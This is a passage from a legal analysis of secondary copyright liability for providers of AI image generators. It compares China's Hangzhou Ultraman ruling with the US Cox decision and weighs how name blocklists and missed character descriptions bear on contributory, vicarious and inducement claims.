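The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against the platform in September 2024, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the decision that December. Because users had supplied the pictures and decided what to make, the first court found the platform responsible only for assisting them. It had no general duty to check every upload in advance, but was liable if it should have known about the infringement and failed to take reasonable precautions. China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025) sets out what the court considered:

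1. The platform had adapted open-source models for its own customers, charged membership fees and rewarded users for publishing models, so it owed more care than a developer that only released a basic model.
2. Ultraman was famous, and pictures of him appeared on the platform's home page and under a heading for "IP Works", so the infringement was obvious.
3. A generator's results are usually random and hard for a platform to foresee, but the add-on produced Ultraman consistently and anyone could reuse it.
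4. The platform had told users that it would not review their uploads. After the lawsuit began, it blocked the material and started checking for infringement, which proved that it could have done so earlier.

The court awarded 30,000 yuan and ordered the platform to stop infringing. It also rejected the platform's defence under China's safe harbour for online services, according to Hogan Lovells.

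The third point matters for indirect prompts. If a provider's duty depends on whether it can foresee the picture, it has less responsibility for a vague prompt that produces a different hero each time. But He and colleagues found that "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario, so a result can be predictable even when the prompt is general and the model has no add-on. A court using the Hangzhou approach could therefore expect a provider to test short, ordinary prompts for famous characters, at least if such tests are affordable.

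The court also judged precautions by the technology available at the time of the infringement. A keyword filter that was reasonable in 2023 may therefore be inadequate once vision-language models can check pictures cheaply.

This approach differs sharply from *Cox*, under which failing to take a precaution is not enough to prove intent. The two might still lead to the same result on the Hangzhou facts, because an American judge could treat the home page and the "IP Works" heading as encouragement, or consider the Ultraman add-on tailored to infringement. The results are more likely to differ for a plain generator that blocks names and promotes nothing. Its provider would have a good defence to a contributory claim in the United States, but a Chinese court could still ask whether it should have done more.

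### Does a blocklist help or hurt the provider?

A name blocklist can support either side. The provider can cite the list as proof that it discourages infringement. A copyright owner can reply that blocking the word "Batman" shows the provider knew the model could draw him.

Under *Cox*, the provider has the stronger argument. The blocklist suggests knowledge, which a studio's letter would prove anyway, but knowledge alone no longer makes the provider contributorily liable. Discouraging infringement, however, counts directly against inducement. *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider* (Mann) notes that Thomas relied on Cox's repeated efforts to discourage infringement. Those efforts were weak, given how few accounts Cox closed. A filter that stops most requests for Batman by name is much stronger evidence of good faith, even though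 a description gets past it.

The blocklist is more dangerous to the provider in a vicarious liability claim, because it shows that the provider can control what users make. The studios already cite Midjourney's and MiniMax's nudity filters as evidence of such control. A provider can respond that recognising a name is much easier than recognising a character in a picture, but that argument weakens as detectors improve.

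The Hangzhou court treated safeguards that the platform added after a complaint as proof that it could have acted sooner. US federal courts generally don't allow later precautions as proof of culpable conduct, so that people are not punished for fixing a problem. They may allow them as proof of control or feasibility if the defendant disputes those points. A provider that claims it cannot recognise Batman therefore risks having a filter that it later adds to detect him used as evidence against that claim.

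### The incentive to go beyond names

*Cox* weakens one reason for building better safeguards. Under the older test, a provider could be liable if it knew its blocklist was failing and didn't use a simple remedy. Now it can argue that failing to improve the filter does not encourage infringement. A name blocklist and terms of service that forbid infringement may be enough to defeat a contributory claim, and they cost far less than checking every picture.

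The decision may also make providers more willing to find out how well their safeguards work. Testing a generator with thousands of descriptions creates a record of how often it draws protected characters, and under the older test that record could have established contributory liability. The record is less risky now, but in a direct claim, proof that the company knew it was infringing could still increase the damages. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) also warns that design choices and internal messages can be evidence of inducement. A test report would be more incriminating alongside an email celebrating the subscribers those characters had attracted than alongside one proposing a better filter.

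Direct and vicarious liability still give providers a reason to check finished pictures, because neither depends on intent. The fair use defence gives them another, because infringing pictures could weaken it. These incentives may be stronger than the one *Cox* removed, but their strength depends on questions the Midjourney court has not yet answered. If judges decide that users alone make the copies and that subscription fees are not a direct financial benefit, providers would have little legal reason in the United States to check for more than names.

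### Is it inducement to ignore descriptions?

A provider accused of inducement will say that it has encouraged nobody to infringe, because it blocks names, forbids infringement and sells a tool that most people use lawfully. It will add that it cannot list every description of every character. *Grokster* and *Cox* both rejected liability based only on a failure to prevent infringement. Ronald Mann expects *Cox* to feature in disputes over AI that goes wrong in ways nobody designed, and an accidental picture of Spider-Man fits that description well.

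A copyright owner's best reply is that the provider has chosen how far its safeguards go. The provider trained the model on the character, knows from published tests that descriptions can produce it without its name, can check the finished picture, and keeps charging for the results. *Grokster* allows a court to consider a missing filter together with other evidence of intent. A provider could even block names but let through the pictures customers want in order to look responsible while keeping those customers.

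Without evidence of such a plan, the provider has the stronger argument under current US law. Published tests prove only knowledge, and a filter may be weak because a better one would cost too much or block harmless requests. Sotomayor's approach, which seven justices rejected, would help the owner, because a provider that repeatedly receives the same description and sees the same character come out may be substantially certain of the next result.

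Inducement is especially hard to prove when a picture shows a protected character by accident, because the provider must have intended people to infringe. A studio would struggle to show that a company encouraged someone to copy Spider-Man when neither of them had him in mind. The studios' direct claim suits those pictures better. Inducement is more plausible when users deliberately describe a character, because the provider can encourage the attempt. If a company used its help page to tell customers to describe any character whose name the filter rejects, that would be an affirmative step to promote infringement, and the blocklist would be a poor defence.
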